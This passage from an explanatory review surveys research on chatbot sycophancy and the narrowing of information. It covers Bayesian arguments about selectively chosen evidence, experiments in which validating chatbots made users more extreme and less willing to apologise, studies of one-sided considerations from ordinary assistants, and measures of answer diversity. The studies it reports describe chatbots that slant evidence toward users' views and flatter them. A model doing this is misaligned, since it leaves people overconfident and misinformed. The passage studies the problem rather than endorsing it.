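Some of the increase may also come from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and then asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. The "yeah" suggests that the chatbot had just offered them. Accepting an offer is a weaker sign of selective exposure than asking a one-sided question unprompted.

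Apart from querying, only the difference in agreement between the consonant and neutral chatbots was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The p-values for attitudes, essays, trust and extremeness were between 0.05 and 0.1. These comparisons assume that the people recruited for the two experiments were alike. The comparison between the consonant and dissonant chatbots doesn't need this assumption, and it showed clear differences in querying, essays and agreement.

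People noticed the chatbot's slant when it opposed their view but not when it agreed with them. They rated the dissonant chatbot as significantly more biased against their view than the neutral one, but their ratings of the consonant and neutral chatbots did not differ significantly. People need to recognise a slant to know how to interpret the evidence in an answer.

### Why selected evidence makes people more certain

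Suppose a woman wants to know whether forgiving student debt leads graduates to start more businesses, and considers both answers equally likely. Studies of the question are unreliable, so 60 per cent of them support the claim if it is true and 40 per cent support it if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each supporting study multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each opposing study divides them by 1.5.

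If the claim is true, a fair sample of 25 studies would typically include 15 in favour and 10 against. The five extra supporting studies multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6, which makes her 88 per cent sure. If the claim is false, she would typically see the opposite split and her confidence would fall to 12 per cent.

Now suppose she tells a chatbot that she thinks the claim is true, and it picks studies as if she were right. She then sees the same mix of studies whether or not the claim is true.

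| Studies read | Fair sample, claim true | Fair sample, claim false | Chosen to fit her guess, claim true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 25 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 50 | 98% | 2% | 98% |

Every study the chatbot selected is real and her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly treats the selection as a fair sample. If she had guessed that the claim was false, she would have become just as sure that it was false.

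Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version. Let *p*(*h*) be a person's belief in hypothesis *h*. The person states a hypothesis *h\**, choosing each one with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the chatbot replies with evidence *d* that is typical of a world where *h\** is true. The average belief in *h* afterwards is

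Σ<sub>d</sub> [*p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)] × Σ<sub>h\*</sub> *p*(*d* | *h\**) *p*(*h\**) = Σ<sub>d</sub> *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*)

The sum over *h\** equals *p*(*d*), so it cancels the denominator. In the example, half of a group of undecided people would guess that the claim is true and half that it is false. After 25 studies, the first half would be about 88 per cent sure of the claim and the second half about 12 per cent, so individuals would become more certain while the group's average belief stayed at 50 per cent.

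The result depends on people not knowing about the selection. If the woman knew that the chatbot would show her the same mix whether the claim was true or false, she would learn nothing from it and remain at 50 per cent. She can learn something from a partly slanted chatbot if she knows how it selects studies. Suppose that, after hearing her guess, it shows eight supporting studies in ten if the claim is true and six in ten if it is false. If she sees six in ten and takes them for a fair sample, her confidence rises to 69 per cent. If she knows how the chatbot selects studies, it falls to 26 per cent, because a chatbot that favours her guess would probably have shown her more supporting studies if the claim were true.

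Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all the numbers were even. A natural guess is that they increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it. After each of the first two rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

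When the new sequences were random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. Average confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale, as it should when a guess is wrong. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences without instructions about which to pick, only 5.9 per cent found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points. Similarly, when the researchers told it to pick sequences that fitted each guess, 8.4 per cent found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

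This supports the mathematical argument, but a number puzzle is very different from a political opinion. The default chatbot may also have responded as if the task were to illustrate each guess. Batista and Griffiths mention this possible explanation, along with preference training and the tendency of next-token predictors to continue a text consistently. Their experiment can't distinguish between the three explanations.

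### Chatbots with instructions to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to validate the user's view and another to question it, and gave a third no such instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

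The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones had the opposite effect. The third experiment tested facts and validation separately. One-sided facts explained most of the change in attitudes, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the Bayesian account, in which selected evidence can change beliefs without praise. People also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, much as in the second experiment of Sharma and colleagues.

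These effects came from chatbots that the researchers had told to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

When a chatbot agrees with people about a personal dispute, it can make them less willing to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns.

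People who received support felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone made no significant difference to either outcome, so the effect came from whose side the reply took. These figures compare replies that agreed with the person with replies that didn't agree or were critical. Every group received advice, so the figures can't show how much of the difference came from support making people more stubborn and how much from the other replies making them more willing to apologise.

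Longer studies of sycophantic chatbots have also concentrated on relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week experiment and concludes that such chatbots change how people approach those closest to them. Several weeks of agreement may not have a similar effect on opinions about public policy.

### Conversations with ordinary assistants

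Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people also become more extreme after talking to a chatbot that behaves like a normal assistant. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or rating an economic policy. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. Their opening message normally included their leaning.

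On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's side. To rule out the influence of what users said later, the researchers also sent fixed opening messages that differed only in their leaning. The chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the message's leaning. They then sent these messages to 102 other models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations.

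This study gives more direct evidence on consonant information than either experiment by Sharma and colleagues, because it compares the arguments that people with opposite leanings receive. However, the researchers instructed the chatbot to imitate ChatGPT, including how far it sides with users, and gave the other models the same instructions, which may account for some of the slant. The study also tests finished assistants, so it can't show whether the slant comes from next-token training.

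Yet the conversations brought people's decisions closer together. Without a chatbot, the decisions of people with opposite leanings differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced the difference by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the difference to grow.

A more sycophantic version, in which 77 per cent of the considerations supported the user, removed almost all of this convergence but did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think people still learned useful information from the ordinary chatbot and allowed for its usual slant, like the woman who knows how her chatbot selects studies. Two results support this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, and the ordinary chatbot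 improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer.

The result may not apply to firmly held beliefs. In most of the tasks, people faced an unfamiliar problem and had formed a leaning only moments earlier. Someone who has opposed debt forgiveness for years has more reasons to resist the other side's arguments, and may be less alert to a slant towards her own view.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with *deliberative polls*. In these polls, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts, and researchers measure their opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans about 65 real policy proposals from earlier polls. Three-quarters of them discussed the proposals with a model, while the rest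 talked to one about travel.

Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the conversations with models as it had in the polls. The polls had also reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but after the conversations the gap was 0.03 points larger, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the group that talked about travel.

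They suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test it. The polls also differed from the conversations with models in many other ways. Poll participants met people who disagreed with them and heard from experts, whereas the conversations with models lasted ten minutes on average. A chatbot could fail to reduce polarisation because it doesn't provide that contact. The results are evidence that talking to a model doesn't replace a deliberative poll, but they don't show that models make partisans more polarised.

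In the newest of these experiments, sycophancy affected how people felt about a conversation more than what they believed. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues studied 616 people in the UK for *The AI's Poker Face* (2026). Most talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some spoke to a version that had to defend one of these positions, and others to a version with no assigned position. A control group recorded their views without talking to a model.

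Another model classified 87 to 98 per cent of the conversations in each group as sycophantic. People in those conversations felt their chatbot agreed with them more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. This comparison is weak, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were classified as not sycophantic. The classifier also counted heavily softened disagreement as sycophancy, so a conversation could be labelled sycophantic even if the chatbot argued against the user.

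Compared with the control group, the version with no assigned position moved opinions towards "not far enough" by 0.37 points on average on an 11-point scale. It had a larger effect on people who began with the opposite view. According to the researchers' statistical model, two people who started five points apart would end up about 4.5 points apart after talking to it, compared with 5.1 in the control group. If the chatbot had mainly reinforced each person's view, that distance should have grown.

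## Whether many people end up with the same information

If a chatbot agrees with each of its users, people with opposite views get different information. If it gives everyone the typical answer, they all get the same information, however narrow it is.

### Diversity within and between people

*Shannon entropy* measures how evenly something is spread over several categories. It has the same formula as the entropy of text, here with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit:

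H = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

The entropy of a person's information is the sum of *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*<sub>i</sub>), where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share that takes position *i*. It is 0 bits for someone who sees only one position and 1 bit for someone who sees two positions equally. An 80/20 split gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits.

Suppose two people read equal amounts about student debt, one in favour of forgiveness and one against. Part of the entropy of their combined reading comes from differences between what each person reads. That part equals the combined entropy minus the average of their individual entropies.

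| What the two people get | Each person | The pair | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own side | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% their own side | 0.72 | 1 | 0.28 |
| The same balanced answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same 80/20 answer | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| The same one-sided answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair has 1 bit whether each person sees a different side or both see a balanced answer, so measuring only the whole population would not distinguish these situations. The pair loses information only when both people get the same lopsided answer, which is the risk with typical answers.

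### An experiment with newspaper readers

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both levels in a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post. For 38 days in late 2024, some readers who searched the newspaper's site saw the ordinary results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles, while the others saw only the ordinary results. The researchers sorted what people read into topics and calculated the *effective number* of topics, which is the number of equally common topics that would give the same spread.

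| | Ordinary results | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, whole audience | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Readers who met a widely read topic | 37% | 55% |
| The same, counting only articles they opened | 36.9% | 35.1% |

AI answers gave readers more in common, but they also exposed each reader, and the audience as a whole, to a wider range of topics. In the simulations by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, by contrast, recommendations made people more alike without adding much to the variety each person saw.

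The wider range of topics for each reader and the greater overlap between readers depend largely on counting every answer shown on screen as read. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, the average reader's range of topics did not differ significantly between the groups, though the audience as a whole still read about a wider range. The researchers also inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited, without analysing its text. Because they measured topics rather than viewpoints, an answer about student debt would count the same whether it gave one side or both.

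### Claims from 27 models and a web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* measures the range of factual claims that models make. No users took part. The researchers sent 27 models 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. These included general subjects such as nuclear weapons, and public figures and historical events from 12 countries. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The score for each topic was

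*D* = exp(−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of claims with meaning *i*. The exponential turns entropy into an effective number of claims. By this formula, a 50/50 split between two claims counts as 2 and an 80/20 split as 1.65.

Every model scored lower than a simple web search, meaning up to 40 pages that Google returned for the topic's name. The search averaged 3,110, about 19 per cent more than the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, at 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers could not sample the search results as completely as the models' answers.

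Retrieval made answers more varied, raising a model's score by an estimated 656 from an average of 940 without it. Small models scored about 219 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 lower. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more of their training text, which makes their answers to different prompts on a topic more alike.

These scores compare what a population could find by asking in 200 different ways with what it could find on 40 web pages, but hardly anyone asks that many ways or reads that many pages. A person who asks one question may well get more claims from a chatbot's answer than from the single page they would have opened. The measure also counts false claims, which may account for some of the web's extra diversity.

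Scores rose over about three years of model releases in every family except Qwen. This is evidence against the idea that models are steadily becoming narrower, but it doesn't rule out knowledge collapse, which also depends on how much people rely on the models.

The gains from retrieval were larger for countries whose topics had more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). For five of the eight countries the researchers could check, the models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia, and the reverse was never significantly true. People around the world who ask in English may therefore all get the account given in English-language sources.

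*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested leading models in two other domains. The models often gave only a small, standard subset of the many valid answers.

### Real questions to ChatGPT and Google's results

In *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 234,839 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 and trained a classifier to judge whether a search engine could have handled each message. It classed 79 per cent of the messages as "non-searchable".

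Requests to write fiction, create images, play a role or edit text dominated the non-searchable group, so that figure does not mean people had found a new way to look things up. The classifier also labelled a message searchable only if its confidence was at least 90 per cent, which put doubtful cases in the non-searchable group. Yu and colleagues conclude that non-searchable messages cover a wider range, based on the message furthest from the average in each group (1.083 against 1.042). But the published 95th percentiles for the two groups are identical.

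For a sample of the searchable questions, the researchers compared Google's results with ChatGPT's answers. They represented each text as a point in space and measured diversity as the distance from the average to the farthest point. Google's top five results scored 1.052 and ChatGPT's answers scored 1.027. Google scored higher on most topics, but ChatGPT scored higher on creative ones, 1.190 to 1.114. Using only Google's first result made little difference, so Google's advantage did not come from having five texts per question.

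The gap is about 2 per cent and measures the spread of answers across many different questions, so it can't show whether one person who asks about student debt would find more views on Google. It is consistent with the 27-model study's finding that the web as a whole is more varied than a model's answers.

Yu and colleagues also found that the range of people's messages shrank by 4.6 per cent between the start of a conversation and the 70th turn. People tended to send more unusual messages after more unusual answers, but the association was very small. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's unusualness score predicted a 0.5 per cent rise in the next message's score. The data are observational, and the association could arise because an unusual subject makes both the answer and the next message unusual.

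### Why training after the base model narrows answers

A base model that reproduces its training text should also reproduce much of its variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training removes some of it because raters like familiar text. In their account, the reward for a reply *y* is

*r*(*y*) = *r*<sub>true</sub>(*y*) + α log π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)

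where *r*<sub>true</sub> is how good the reply is, π<sub>0</sub> is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text. Putting this reward into the solution for preference training, π(*y*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × e<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup>, gives

π(*y*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)<sup>γ</sup> × e<sup>*r*<sub>true</sub>(*y*)/β</sup>, with γ = 1 + α/β

When several replies are equally good, only the first factor matters. That factor works like a lower temperature, with γ in place of 1/*T*. If α equals β, then γ is 2. Two equally good answers with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent in the base model then end up at 94 and 6 per cent, and the entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.32 bits.

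The same sharpening can also increase agreement with users. If a user's opinion moves a base model's answer by 20 percentage points, from 40 to 60 per cent, a γ of 2 increases the shift to 38 points. Raters who care only about familiar wording could therefore make a model agree with its users more, if the base model already tended to agree with them.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. But predictable text may also be clearer, so some of this preference may be for better writing. Because the estimates used the average probability per token, they are better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it narrows whole answers.

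Asking a model for several replies along with their probabilities makes its answers more varied. Models asked to name a US state kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a set of states with probabilities, it gave a distribution close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, this kind of request made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The model can evidently still produce less typical answers, though ordinary requests rarely bring them out.

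Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes a model's outputs less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises earlier work that mostly attributes the loss to preference training. In one of the studies it cites, instruction tuning preserved diversity but preference training reduced it, until 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA each got answers from a model that all meant the same thing. Many of those questions have a correct answer, so some of that sameness is desirable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on examples can leave outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

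*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) instead traces the problem to training models to follow instructions. When a model should have chosen evenly among several options, it picked the same one more than 94 per cent of the time. In some cases, the most likely option's lead in log probability exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Even raising the sampling temperature to 2 would leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

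In the open models that Yang and colleagues followed, sycophancy rose mainly during instruction tuning. If preference training causes most of the narrowing, the two problems arise at different stages of training, and a developer who fixed one would still have the other.

### How similar different models are

People could get more varied answers by using several models, but only if the models' answers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real users, collecting 50 replies per request from each model. The researchers scored the similarity of each pair of replies on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. For 79 per cent of requests, replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a collection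 of iPhone cases.

These scores look less striking when compared with scores for replies that answer the same request with different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* measured a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between such replies, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. Replies to the same request are similar partly because they share a topic, such as iPhone cases. Pairs in the original data still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

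The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In the re-analysis, 80.5 per cent of 750 replies from 15 newer models compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of 12 topics. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and many people might also choose a river. Changing the prompt reliably increased diversity in the re-analysis, which fits the results of Zhang and colleagues.

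Most of this evidence comes from creative requests. A second chatbot may add more new information on factual or political questions, especially if both chatbots search the web, because they often cite different sites.

### Which sites people visit

Browsing records show which websites people visit, but not what a chatbot's answers contain. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that American web users visited more distinct websites each week after they began using a chatbot, based on data from 2019 to 2024. They also tracked 308 Chrome users in 2025. These users visited about 6 sites in sessions with a chatbot and no search engine, 17 in sessions with only a search engine, and 21 in sessions with both.

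The chatbot-only sessions were also much shorter. When Gholami and colleagues compared each person's own sessions and adjusted for length, chatbot-only sessions were not significantly narrower than search-only ones. People also choose when to start using a chatbot, and someone who starts using one for a new project would probably have visited more sites anyway.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined visits that came directly from ChatGPT or Google between October 2024 and July 2025. People went on to an outside site in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Many of the ChatGPT sessions probably did not involve looking for information, so the gap overstates the difference for comparable questions.

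Shi and colleagues also measured how concentrated these visits were, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over sites) to 1 (all to one site):

| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| All households together | 0.0055 | 0.0191 |
| One household in one week, with at least 10 visits from each service | 0.130 | 0.077 |

ChatGPT spread its visitors over a wider range of sites than Google did across the population, but over a narrower range within the busiest households. Different households seem to have used it to reach different specialist sites, which resembles the entropy example when each person sees only their own side. But the households probably differed more in their tasks than in their opinions, since academic, reference and software sites made up a larger share of visits from ChatGPT than of visits from Google.

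Only an experiment can show whether AI search itself changes which sites people visit. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both* describes an experiment by Stephanie Wang and colleagues with 1,100 American Chrome users. For a week, the researchers sent one group's Google searches to AI Mode, which replaces the usual page of links with a written answer. The rate of clicks to outside sites fell by 18.8 percentage points. The share of people who clicked on a link fell by 21.2 points for Reddit, 12.5 for news sites and 9.9 for Wikipedia.

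These people had to use AI Mode, whereas those in the study by Gholami and colleagues could combine a chatbot with ordinary search whenever they liked. That may be why the first group visited fewer outside sites from their searches while the second visited more sites overall.
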